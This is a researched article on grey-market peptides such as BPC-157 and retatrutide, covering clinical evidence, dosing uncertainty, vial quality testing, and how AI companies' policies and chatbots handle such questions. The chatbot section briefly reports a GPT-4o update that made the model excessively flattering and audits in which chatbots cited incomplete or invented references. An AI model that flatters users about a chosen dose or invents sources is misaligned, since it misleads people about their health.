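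The knee study has other problems. Four patients also received thymosin beta-4, another peptide, and the researchers relied on patients' own accounts, collected after different lengths of time. The three uncontrolled studies are not fully independent of each other, because they share a first author, E. Lee, and appeared in the same journal.

None of the five studies tested BPC-157 in people with tendon injuries, which are the reason many people buy it. The organisations that nominated the peptide for compounding had listed tendonitis among its uses, but FDA staff found no clinical study in people with that condition and did not evaluate that use.

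### Why the counts disagree

Writers give different totals for the number of people in BPC-157 studies, mostly because they count patients differently. The figure of 30 people in three pilot studies includes the 16 knee patients whom the researchers contacted, the 12 women with cystitis and the two adults who received infusions. Mateescu and colleagues say "fewer than 30". Yuan and colleagues put the knee study at 12 patients, apparently leaving out the four who also received thymosin beta-4, which brings the total to 26.

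Both counts omit the two enema studies. The "46 colitis patients" in some accounts are those who completed the 2005 trial. 53 patients entered it, and only about half of them received BPC-157. Across all five studies, about 81 people received the peptide. BPC-157 has therefore been tested in people in a randomised trial, but that colitis trial is over 20 years old and tested a form that hardly anyone buys.

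Many accounts include a sixth study, but it should not be counted because FDA staff found no results from it. In 2015 a company registered a safety trial in Mexico, planning to give tablets or placebo to 42 healthy volunteers. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a trial conducted on 42 patients, but 42 was only the planned enrolment, and Józwiak and colleagues say the company cancelled it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tablets caused problems, or whether the trial stopped for an unrelated reason such as money.

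### What 30 people can rule out

None of the studies appears to have reported a serious adverse event. Supporters often cite this as evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many people were studied. Under the rule of three, if nobody in a group of *n* people has a particular event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 30 people, that is 10%.

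The 3 comes from a calculation that assumes each person has the same chance *p* of a serious reaction. The chance that none of the 30 people has one is then (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, which is close to the 3/30, or 10%, given by the rule of three. If one person in 20 had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing none among 30 people.

The three pilot studies make an event rate above roughly 10% unlikely, but they can't exclude a rate of 5% or 1%. Excluding a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people without an event. Counting all 81 people lowers the upper limit to about 3.7%, but this treats an enema that barely enters the blood as equivalent to an infusion into a vein.

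Even the 10% figure is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the researchers would have noticed every serious event, and FDA staff could not tell how most of the studies monitored safety. The rule also covers only harms that appear during follow-up. Watching two adults for three days provides no information about cancer or about an immune reaction that develops over months of injections. No study participants received injections under the skin, so the rule can't give any limit for that route.

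Reports from ordinary use add little evidence. By December 2025, the FDA's main database of drug reactions contained three reports about BPC-157. In one, a woman had nine days of redness and swelling where she had injected it, but she was also injecting thymosin. In another, a man went to an emergency room short of breath, and the report contained few other details.

The third report is more informative. A 40-year-old woman's skin and gums darkened after she used a "research purposes only" product containing BPC-157 and TB-500. The same thing happened when she tried it again, and she had no further reactions after she stopped. FDA staff thought the product was the likely cause but could not say which peptide was responsible. Three reports are very few for such a popular substance, but compounding pharmacies generally do not report reactions to the FDA, and people who buy a vial online may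 not think to report them.

### Why no one can derive a dose

Almost all of the research normally used to choose a dose for a new drug is missing for BPC-157. Researchers usually start by finding the range over which a drug's effect in animals grows with the dose. They then measure how much reaches the blood in people by the intended route, raise the dose cautiously in volunteers, and compare several doses in patients.

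Most of the animal studies used either 10 nanograms or 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and the 2026 study of rats' legs used 20 micrograms. The highest of these doses is 2,000 times the lowest. The Zagreb group sometimes compared two doses a thousandfold apart and found that they worked about equally well, as in the colon experiment. The smaller dose may already have produced the full effect, in which case the lowest effective dose is smaller still. Something other than the drug might also have made the treated animals heal better. We can't tell which from these experiments because they did not identify a dose at which the benefit begins to fade.

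Applying animal results to people is just as uncertain. After injection into muscle, 14–19% of the peptide reached the bloodstream in rats and 45–51% in dogs. Because these figures differ by about a factor of three, neither species is a reliable guide to absorption in people. The Xi'an group converted a rat dose to a human dose using body surface area, but no trial has tested whether that dose is safe or effective.

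Sources appear to disagree about whether any human measurements exist. Mateescu and colleagues report a half-life of under 30 minutes in the two adults who received infusions, while FDA staff say there is no information for assessing how the human body handles the drug. The half-life fits the animal results and is a useful first measurement, but it can't be used to set a dose. Both participants were over 55, the researchers did not fully describe how they measured the peptide, and an infusion doesn't show how much of the drug an injection under the skin would deliver.

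The doses that circulate online are informal extrapolations from animal studies. Nobody has shown that a common dose works better than half as much, or that twice as much is dangerous, though many users may feel well on it. A chatbot that calls such a dose "standard" is describing what users commonly take, but the person asking may well mistake this for a medical finding.

### Could new blood vessels feed a tumour?

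The most serious theoretical worry about BPC-157 is that it might help a small, undetected cancer to grow. It may help tendons heal by activating the receptor for VEGF, a protein that promotes the growth of new blood vessels. Tumours also need new blood vessels to grow, and some cancer drugs work by blocking VEGF.

Józwiak and colleagues raised possible long-term risks of this kind in their January 2025 review. Sikiric's group argued in a published reply that BPC-157 restrains the harmful effects of blood-vessel growth and nitric oxide while preserving the useful ones. According to Józwiak and colleagues, the group called the cancer risk "entirely excluded", citing a 2004 experiment in which the peptide slowed the growth of human melanoma cells and a 2018 study of mice with colon cancer.

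Neither study justifies such confidence. The melanoma experiment used a single cell line, and nobody has repeated it. The mouse study was mainly about cachexia, the severe wasting that cancer can cause. Treated mice kept more of their weight and had somewhat smaller tumours, but the difference in tumour size was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against the idea that BPC-157 makes every tumour grow faster. It provides little evidence about other cancers, or about people with an undiagnosed tumour who inject the peptide for months.

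Józwiak and colleagues also point out that the Zagreb group had earlier reported that BPC-157 "stimulates angiogenesis", the growth of new blood vessels. The two claims could both be true if the peptide acts differently in wounds and in tumours, but the group would have to demonstrate that. The critics have a plausible mechanism for harm, but no study has shown that BPC-157 causes a cancer or speeds one up in an animal or a person.

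The next step would be a long-term cancer study in animals, which regulators normally expect for a drug that people will take for six months or more. FDA staff found no such study. Someone with a history of cancer has more reason to worry than a healthy 25-year-old, but nobody can quantify the risk for either.

### Retatrutide has large trials

Retatrutide is still unapproved, but researchers know a great deal about what it does in people. In a phase 2 trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023, Ania Jastreboff and colleagues gave 338 adults with obesity or excess weight one of several doses of the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. People on the highest dose lost an average of 24% of their body weight, compared with 2% on placebo. Stomach and bowel side effects increased with the dose, and starting at a lower dose made them milder. The drug also raised heart rate.

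In December 2025 Lilly announced the results of a phase 3 trial of retatrutide in 445 people with obesity and knee arthritis. Over 68 weeks, those on the highest dose lost an average of almost 29% of their weight. About 21% of them had abnormal skin sensations, compared with under 1% on placebo, and about 18% stopped treatment because of side effects, compared with 4%. These are company figures, and regulators have yet to examine the full data. Still, a doctor can use them to advise a patient whose skin has started to tingle. No comparable list of side effects and their rates exists for BPC-157.

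Many people have not waited for approval. Researchers have analysed Reddit posts by 13,589 people who said they were using retatrutide, far more than took part in either of these trials. Posts like these can reveal a problem that trials missed, perhaps because staff did not ask about it or because it occurs only when people combine products. They also show what users worry about and how they take the drug outside a clinic.

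Users' posts can't show how often a side effect occurs. People who feel terrible or delighted have more reason to post than people who notice little, and someone who doesn't mention nausea may still have had it. There is no placebo group, so a headache caused by retatrutide can't be distinguished from any other headache. Users may also be wrong about what they took, since the vial could contain a different amount, a contaminant or another drug.

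For the same reasons, the rule of three does not work on Reddit posts. If none of the 13,589 posts had mentioned a stroke, the rule would seem to put the risk below about one in 4,500. But a person who has had a stroke may never post again. A trial can produce a better estimate from far fewer people because its staff contact participants who stop attending.

### How much "unapproved" leaves out

A peptide's approval status is a poor guide to how much is known about it. Retatrutide is not approved anywhere but has been tested in good trials. BPC-157 has one inconclusive randomised trial and a few small studies without control groups. Some peptides have even less evidence. FDA staff found no human studies that supported the proposed uses of KPV, TB-500 or MOTS-c, according to Drug Topics (2026). The evidence for off-label uses of approved drugs also ranges from strong to almost absent.

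The main uncertainty about a grey-market vial of retatrutide is whether it contains what Lilly tested. Even with a pure vial of BPC-157, the buyer would have no tested dose, no known rate of side effects and no good evidence that it heals anything in people. A chatbot that tells both buyers "there is no human research on this" would be wrong, because thousands of people have taken part in retatrutide trials and there is a little human research on BPC-157.

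## What is in the vial?

Most grey-market vials that laboratories have tested contained the peptide named on the label, but many contained the wrong amount. *Evaluation of Research Grade Peptides Marketed Directly to Consumers* (Mendias and Awan, 2026) examined results for 6,441 samples of 14 peptides. Only 2.4% lacked the named peptide. About a third were as pure as a pharmacy product should be but contained too much or too little peptide. Sellers mostly advertise purity, typically "99%", and that figure can be accurate even if the vial contains bacterial debris or the wrong amount of peptide.

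### Five properties behind "99% pure"

| Property | What it means | Usual test | Covered by a purity figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The vial contains the named peptide | Mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules | Not by itself |
| Chromatographic purity | The peptide's share of everything the detector registers | Liquid chromatography | Yes |
| Amount | Milligrams of the peptide in the vial | Chromatography, compared with a reference sample of known strength | No |
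| Sterility | No living bacteria or fungi | An attempt to grow microbes from the contents | No |
| Endotoxin | Little or no debris from the outer wall of certain bacteria | A reagent that reacts with the debris | No |

In liquid chromatography, a technician dissolves some of the powder and pumps it through a narrow column packed with fine particles. Different molecules cling to the particles for different lengths of time, so they leave the column one after another. A detector, which usually measures how much ultraviolet light the liquid absorbs, records a peak for each. The laboratory divides the area of the main peak by the total area of all the peaks and reports the result as purity.

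Substances that absorb little ultraviolet light produce little or no peak. These include water, many salts, and the sugars that manufacturers add to bulk up freeze-dried powder. The method can also miss a faulty peptide that leaves the column at the same time as the correct one. Mass spectrometry helps identify the main peak, but two peptides with the same amino acids in a different order weigh the same, so the laboratory has to break them up and weigh the pieces to distinguish them.

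Chromatography does not detect bacteria. The physician Hillary Lin warns in *Gray market peptides* that even a 99.9% pure peptide can carry bacterial by-products from a dirty laboratory. Sterility and endotoxin need separate tests, because killing bacteria leaves behind debris that can include endotoxin. Injected endotoxin can cause fever and, in large amounts, a dangerous drop in blood pressure.

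### A truthful certificate and a wrong dose

Suppose a vial labelled 10 mg holds 7 mg of the named peptide, 0.07 mg of faulty peptides, and some water, salt and filler. Chromatography detects only the 7.07 mg of peptide material, and 99% of that is the named peptide. A certificate reporting 99% purity is therefore truthful, even though the vial holds 3 mg less of the peptide than the label states. The shortfall may be unintentional, because someone who weighs out 10 mg of powder also weighs the water and acetate that cling to the peptide.

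Because this vial holds 7 mg instead of 10 mg, each injection contains 30% less than the buyer calculated, however carefully she measures. If her next vial does hold 10 mg and she prepares and measures it in the same way, her dose rises by 43% without her knowing. Retatrutide's side effects increase with the dose, so that rise could make her ill. Nobody can predict what the same rise would do with BPC-157.

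Vials can also be too strong. Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*, bought semaglutide from websites that asked for no prescription. Three vials arrived, and three orders for injection pens turned out to be scams. The vials showed no sign of peptide impurities, but each contained 29–39% more semaglutide than its label stated. A genuine Ozempic pen tested for comparison contained 5% more than its label stated.

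The same study reports "purity" of only 7.7–14.4%, against the 99% that the sellers claimed. The Los Angeles Times' *Buying Peptides Online?* repeats that contrast without mentioning that the vials held too much of the drug. The percentages are not comparable, because Ashraf and colleagues divided the weight of semaglutide by the weight of all the powder (3.86 mg out of 50.1 mg in one vial), whereas sellers' figures normally come from peak areas on a chromatogram. The researchers suspected poor purification but did not identify the rest of the powder, and an ordinary filler would give the same result. Anyone who took 7.7% to mean that the vial was weak, and injected more to compensate, would be adding to an overdose.

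### What the laboratory surveys found

Mendias and Awan analysed results that Finnrick, a commercial testing platform, had published between December 2024 and April 2026. They did not test any vials themselves. Laboratories had tested samples from 203 companies by liquid chromatography with ultraviolet or mass-spectrometry detection. Mendias and Awan report no outside funding or conflicts of interest. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

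Each sample was judged against two standards. The looser one, modelled on compounded drugs, required 90–110% of the labelled amount and at least 98% purity. The stricter one, modelled on approved drugs, required 95–105% of the labelled amount and at least 99.5% purity.

| Result | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Met both requirements | 58.4% | 28.9% |
| Pure enough, wrong amount | 32.8% | 44.3% |
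| Right amount, not pure enough | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Failed on both | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Named peptide absent | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Under the looser standard, 91% of the samples would have passed on purity alone, but more than a third of those held the wrong amount. About 68% of retatrutide samples met the looser standard, compared with 22.5% of TB-500 samples. One in ten vials sold as TB-500 contained none of it. Of the vials sold as BPC-157, 3.5% contained none, and a quarter of the rest held at least 15% more than the label stated.

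These percentages may not describe the whole market, because sellers and buyers chose which vials to submit. Sellers may send their best batches, as Mendias and Awan point out, which would make the market look better than it is. It would look worse if buyers sent vials they already distrusted. The survey also had no pharmacy-made vials for comparison, so it can't show how often compounded peptides would fail the same tests.

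Endotoxin results were available for only 243 samples. Laboratories found a measurable amount in 36 (15%), a trace too small to quantify in 133, and none in 74. Purity did not predict which samples were contaminated. Finnrick's own guide gives a lower figure, 8%, for samples tested up to January 2026. Results from after that date or a different cut-off might explain the difference.

Endotoxin can be measurable at levels too low to be dangerous. The usual US limit for injected drugs is 5 endotoxin units per kilogram of body weight per hour, or 350 units for someone who weighs 70 kg. No reading in the survey exceeded 40 units per millilitre. If the laboratories tested the liquid at about the strength people inject, a whole millilitre would contain far less than the limit. The results are therefore better evidence of unclean manufacturing than of a likely fever, but with so few samples, the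 survey could easily have missed a rare, badly contaminated batch.

Ashraf and colleagues found no living microbes in their three vials. In their summary, they report endotoxin in all three, but only one result clearly shows contamination. The other two are "less than" values, which normally mean that the laboratory could set only an upper limit.

Other tests have found much lower purity than the 99.8% median in Mendias and Awan's survey. Timothy Piatkowski, a public-health researcher at the University of Queensland, writes in The Conversation's *Where do peptides come from?* that enhancement drugs he tested from Chinese manufacturers ranged from 0% to 79% pure. He doesn't say which drugs he tested or how many, or whether "purity" meant a share of the peaks or of the powder, so it is hard to tell how far the two results conflict.

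Some published testing comes from businesses with a stake in the trade. In August 2026 Peptide Critic, a price-comparison site, announced results for four vials from a Brooklyn smoke shop, two labelled retatrutide and two labelled NAD+, which is not a peptide. According to its report, *Four Vials Bought at Brooklyn Smoke Shop Fail Identity Testing* (2026), an independent laboratory could not match any of the vials to its label. The laboratory may have done its work properly, but Peptide Critic chose what to test and publish, and a site that compares online prices could gain from bad news about shops. Ashraf and colleagues, by contrast, chose sellers by set criteria and bought the vials themselves.

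### Faulty chains and immune reactions

Chemists usually build a peptide by fixing one amino acid to a solid support and adding the others one at a time. BPC-157 has 15 amino acids, so it needs 14 additions. If each addition worked 99% of the time, 87% of the chains (0.99¹⁴) would be complete. The manufacturer then has to remove the incomplete chains, which is difficult because a chain that lacks one amino acid closely resembles a complete one.

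FDA staff call such chains peptide-related impurities. They worry that the immune system may react to these impurities and to aggregates, which are clumps of peptide molecules that can form during storage or under stress such as heat. The reaction might be an allergy, or it might produce antibodies that stop the drug from working. In the worst case, the antibodies could also attack a similar protein that the body makes.

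FDA staff concluded that they could not rule out such reactions with BPC-157, though they did not identify a patient in whom an impurity had caused one. This is a reason for caution but does not prove harm, and the certificates in circulation cannot settle the question. The two organisations that nominated BPC-157 for compounding supplied certificates with purities of 97.8% and 98.34%. Neither certificate identified the impurities or reported a test for aggregates, bacteria or endotoxin, and most of the other certificates that FDA staff found online gave only a purity result. McMaster University's *The peptide problem* asks, "And what exactly is the other 2 per cent?" It could be nearly harmless, or it could be a faulty peptide that provokes the immune system, and the purity percentage would be the same in both cases.

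### A vial in 42 minutes

*$200 got me a vial of peptides in minutes* describes how Zoe Madden-Smith, a journalist at Re: News in New Zealand, bought retatrutide from a seller she found while looking into the trade on social media. She phoned him at 12.45 pm. In a two-minute call, he offered three peptides "on hand in Auckland", quoted NZ$200 for a 10 mg vial, and asked whether she wanted sterile water for another $40. They met on a residential street, about three metres from builders at work. The exchange took about a minute, and she had the vial by 1.27 pm.

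Before she had left the neighbourhood, he messaged to thank her and offered a discount for referring friends. He then sent a certificate listing the purity of the retatrutide as 99.725%. He did not tell her how many doses the vial held, how to mix the powder or when it would expire.

The figure on the certificate is believable, since most of the samples in Mendias and Awan's survey were about that pure. But the certificate was six months old, and Madden-Smith could not tell whether her vial came from the batch the laboratory tested. A seller can have one good vial tested and send the same certificate with every later batch. Even a certificate for the right batch describes the powder only on the day of the test. Heat and moisture can degrade a peptide afterwards, and a buyer rarely knows how warm the parcel became on the way. FDA staff cite supplier information that freeze-dried BPC-157 is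 stable for about three weeks at room temperature and should be kept below −18 °C for long-term storage.

Madden-Smith took the vial to the NZ Drug Foundation, a charity that offers free, confidential drug testing. Ben Birks Ang, its deputy executive director, shone infrared light through a little of the powder. Chemical bonds absorb infrared light in characteristic patterns, and a computer compares the sample's pattern with a library of known substances. Birks Ang said the results looked as he would expect for peptides, but he could not tell whether the powder contained a peptide, let alone which one. The computer's suggestions included another medicine, which he thought might only be the nearest match in the library. He found none of the dangerous substances he was looking for and called the test inconclusive.

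### What drug checking can do for peptides

Infrared testing is poorly suited to identifying peptides. All peptides have the same kind of bond between their amino acids, so their infrared patterns look alike, and a filler that makes up most of the powder can hide them. Emily Hughes, who leads programmes at the foundation, told Madden-Smith that the reference samples needed to recognise new peptides are hard to obtain because new ones appear so quickly. She still recommends testing, because the foundation's machines can detect dangers such as fentanyl, heavy metals or bacteria. An infrared scan is not sensitive enough to rule out traces of all of these, so a result like Madden-Smith's does not show that a vial is sterile.

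Better equipment can identify a drug and measure its strength. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid testing as a tool for consumer engagement and harm reduction* (Piatkowski, Coomber and colleagues, 2025) describes a steroid-checking trial in Queensland that used mass spectrometry to test samples users had handed in. Of the 46 samples the team could analyse, nine contained something other than the expected compound and 15 were the wrong strength. Two powders logged as unknown peptides were SARMs. The team could not analyse nine samples of growth hormone because it had not developed a method for doing so. Each round of results took two to three months, which is too long for someone who plans to inject this week.

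People who hand in a vial also get to talk to someone who won't tell them off, which may matter as much as the result. Staff at the NZ Drug Foundation ask how the person plans to take the substance and discuss clean needles and wound care. In follow-up interviews, users in the Queensland trial said the results had made them less trusting of their products and more cautious, although people who volunteer for such interviews may already be unusually careful.

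### Quality controls on approved and compounded drugs

Before approving a drug, the FDA reviews the factory, the manufacturing process, the limits on impurities and the evidence that the drug lasts until its expiry date. The company must then test each batch against the approved limits before selling it. For synthetic peptides, Mendias and Awan cite FDA guidance that any new peptide-related impurity should generally make up no more than 0.5% of the drug substance.

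Compounded drugs get fewer checks, although the maker of the raw ingredient must still follow good manufacturing practice, from which the pharmacy is exempt. US compounding standards generally require the finished product to contain 90–110% of the labelled strength. Pharmacies must prepare injections in sterile conditions, but they have to test only some batches for sterility, depending on how they made the batch and how long they intend to keep it. The pharmacist Douglas says the manufacturer must also document tests for identity, purity, potency and contamination for the six peptides in the HHS policy.

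Douglas, who sells these peptides, gives an example of what an inspection can add to laboratory tests. An FDA inspector found that a manufacturer in Hangzhou, China, had not shown that its water was suitable for making drugs. Unsuitable water can introduce endotoxin, which a purity test would miss. Several suppliers to Douglas's pharmacy carried the company's peptides, and most were able to switch to other manufacturers. Douglas says his pharmacy had used the material only to develop formulas and that none had reached a patient.

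A drug can be well made without being approved. *Unapproved peptide therapies and dermatologic care* (Zieneldien, Ma and Grant-Kels, 2026) distinguishes research-use products from the clinical-grade peptides that manufacturers make for human trials. Lilly's trial supplies of retatrutide are clinical-grade.

Some grey-market companies also did consistently well in Mendias and Awan's survey, but a good result last month does not guarantee that the next vial will be good. Buyers get a lower price in return for that risk. Mendias and Awan estimate that a 68-week course of semaglutide costs about $970 on the grey market, $5,000 from a compounding pharmacy and $5,600 as Wegovy, the version approved for weight loss.

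## What do AI companies' rules say, and how do chatbots answer?

OpenAI's usage policies do not mention unapproved drugs, and its main competitors' policies mostly cover illegal, controlled or regulated substances. BPC-157 does not fit neatly into these categories because it is illegal to sell for injection in the United States but legal to own. A chatbot's answer about it therefore depends largely on how the company trained the model to handle risky health questions in general. Two research teams tested chatbots on related subjects in 2025 and found that ChatGPT and Gemini seldom refused to answer, and that poor answers were a bigger problem. Companies have since replaced those models, and neither team set out to study peptides.

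### What OpenAI lets people do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, set out what people may do with its products, while its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. The policies prohibit using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services". OpenAI does not define "illicit" there. An American who sells BPC-157 for injection breaks federal law, so a strict reader could treat the peptide as illicit goods and a request for a supplier as a forbidden use. A dosing question fits the phrase less well, because injecting oneself is not a crime.

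The policies also cover advice that requires a licence. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with medical advice as an example, unless a licensed professional took part. The current ban applies to "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to other people. A company that offers a peptide-dosing chatbot built on an OpenAI model might be breaking the rule, but a man who asks ChatGPT about his own shoulder is not, because he isn't building or offering a tool.

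Even the earlier wording did not stop ChatGPT from discussing medicine. After OpenAI revised its policies in October 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson told businesses in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would keep working as before.

OpenAI has more specific rules for shopping. Its *Commerce policies* (2026) prohibit merchants from listing prescription-only medicines, or supplements marketed for weight loss or bodybuilding, in ChatGPT's shopping features. A research-use peptide does not clearly fit either category. But OpenAI also excludes products designed to evade regulations and merchants who misrepresent what they sell, which would be good grounds for rejecting a vial whose label misstates its purpose. OpenAI's *Ad policies* prohibit drug advertisements and require the company's approval for healthcare advertisements. These rules cover listings and advertisements, not what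 ChatGPT writes when someone asks which peptide websites are reliable.

### What the Model Spec asks of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the company's aims, which include preventing serious harm to users and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". These aims can conflict when someone asks about a peptide. Refusing to discuss BPC-157 protects OpenAI from blame for a bad dose, but the user may then copy a stranger's dose from Reddit.

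Two rules in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec apply to peptide questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists them as "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior" and "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The first again leaves unclear what counts as illicit. Under the second, ChatGPT could explain that no published study has tested BPC-157 injected under the skin, but it should not choose a dose as the user's doctor would. OpenAI lets developers change the second rule, so a clinic's app might give more specific advice than ChatGPT.

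OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later changes. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which say the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse with them and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. A 16-year-old who asks how to inject a peptide should therefore get a more restrictive answer than an adult, if ChatGPT recognises his age. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A user who asks for the standard dose of BPC-157 is relying on such a premise, because nobody has established a standard dose.

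OpenAI reorganised the document again on 29 October 2026, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that some principles in the update are meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act.

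A new passage in OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should instead raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, and help the person think. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. For a peptide, the passage supports telling the user about the missing trials and the uncertain strength of the vial, then leaving the decision to him. It does not settle whether ChatGPT should also give a dose.

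Thezvi points out that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. That criticism applies to peptides, where respect for the user's choice and concern for his safety can lead to different answers. According to thezvi, OpenAI also shifted the emphasis of its highest-level rules from preventing physical harm towards protecting privacy and obeying the law. If training follows that change, it should affect sourcing questions more than dosing questions, because the seller is the one breaking the law. Overall, thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one in practice.

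OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. A flattering model would be a poor check on someone who has already picked a dose and wants to hear that it is fine.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

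Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids using its chatbot, Claude, to acquire or exchange illegal or controlled substances. Businesses that use Claude to give the public medical guidance must have a qualified professional review it and must disclose the use of AI. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model itself should behave, is more relevant to the peptide question than OpenAI's usage policies are. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Injecting BPC-157 at home is such an activity in the United States.

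Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars instructions for obtaining illegal or regulated substances. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google also wants the chatbot to avoid harmful medical claims that conflict with scientific consensus. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a model that developers can download, names both illegal drugs and "regulated/controlled substances" and forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine. The policy xAI published for its chatbot Grok in January 2025 is much shorter. It requires users to obey the law and not cause critical harm to anyone's life, including their own, but does not list particular drugs.

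| Company | Dosing question about BPC-157 | Sourcing question about BPC-157 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No specific rule; general information fits the Model Spec better than a personal dose | Possibly "illicit goods" |
| Anthropic | No specific rule; the constitution leans towards autonomy if the activity is legal and risky only to the user | Prohibited if the vial counts as an illegal substance |
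| Google | No specific rule; Gemini should not present an untested dose as medically established | Possibly a "regulated" substance |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Possibly unlicensed medical practice | Possibly a "regulated" substance |
| xAI | No specific rule | Only the general duty to obey the law |

Taken literally, "regulated" covers every medicine, including aspirin. Google and Meta presumably mean something narrower, since it would be absurd if a chatbot could not explain where to buy aspirin, but their meaning could either include or exclude unapproved drugs. The answer may also depend on the user's country, since Australia names BPC-157 as a prescription-only medicine.

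None of these companies has a separate rule for approved drugs used off-label. OpenAI's restriction on licensed advice applies both to a tool that tells people how much Ozempic to take for weight loss and to one that tells them how much BPC-157 to take. If a chatbot treats BPC-157 more strictly, the difference must come from broader rules about harm, accuracy and the law, or from the model's training.

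### Refusing the subject or limiting the answer

A chatbot can refuse to discuss a topic, or discuss it and leave out the risky part. If someone asks for a starting dose of BPC-157, the chatbot might decline in one sentence, or it might explain that no trial has established a dose, that the commonly cited figures come from animal experiments, and that a vial may hold more or less than its label states. Neither answer includes a dose, but the second gives the person reasons to reconsider and some idea of what could go wrong.

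In 2025 OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle risky requests. Under the older method, refusal training, a model learns to judge whether a request is acceptable and then either answer fully or decline. This works badly when the same question could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone about to inject a peptide. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper by OpenAI researchers from August 2025, describes training a model on the safety of its answer instead, so that it doesn't have to guess the user's intention first. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. In September 2025 it changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers more helpful and more open about their limits.

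In training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The two are multiplied, so an answer has to do reasonably well on both to earn a high reward. The scores below are invented to show how this might work for the BPC-157 question.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A dose copied from a forum, with no explanation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
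| No dose, but an account of the evidence, the doubts about the vial and the symptoms that need urgent care | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The limited answer gets the highest reward because it is much more useful than the refusal and much safer than the forum dose. But if the people who set the safety standard thought a common forum dose was nearly harmless, they might give the second answer 0.8 for safety. Its reward would then be 0.64, and training would favour it. With this method, a company can choose something between refusal and full help, but it still has to decide how dangerous it is to state a dose that nobody has tested.

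The researchers reported that the new method made answers more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe, particularly for questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Their main example was a question about how to ignite a firework compound, which can endanger other people as well as the person asking. The risk from a peptide usually falls on the person asking, so the company may have to weigh it differently.

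A limited answer can also be a bad one if the chatbot buries the useful part under warnings, or omits so much that the user can't tell anything is missing. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to one ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, would reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats. This is an improvement for most questions, but the most important part of an answer about BPC-157 is the caveat that no one knows the right dose. A model trained to drop caveats would need to keep this one.

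### An audit in which chatbots almost never refused

In February 2025, a team led by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. The study appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the team asked ten questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each area rated the answers.

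Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were judged problematic, including 19.6% (49 answers) judged highly problematic. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, one to a question about anabolic steroids and the other to a question about unconventional cancer treatments. The other four chatbots did not refuse the steroid question.

Of the five areas, answers were worst on nutrition, second worst on athletic performance and best on vaccines. A likely reason is that public-health bodies have studied and explained vaccines for decades, whereas much of the writing about sport and diet comes from enthusiasts and sellers. This problem is probably worse for peptides.

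Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. "How much BPC-157 should I take?" is open-ended, while "Has the FDA approved BPC-157?" has a single correct answer. The chatbots also sounded confident, gave few caveats, and often cited references that were incomplete or invented.

The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem, so the 49.6% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users get bad advice. Still, someone who has spent a week on peptide forums may well ask a question that already assumes a false claim. The lack of refusals is also informative, because the study's questions gave the chatbots plenty of opportunities to decline.

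### Advice on injecting, from four models

Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, used questions closer to those that peptide users ask. In July 2025 they asked four models 12 questions about injecting drugs. Most of the questions were about wheel filters, which fit on a syringe and remove particles and bacteria from a dissolved tablet. The researchers scored the answers against advice from established harm-reduction services, giving one point for each item covered correctly, half a point for a partly correct item, and nothing for a missing or wrong one.

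| Model | General information | Particular situations | Finding local services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 89% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 4 | 7% | 29% | 25% | 18% |

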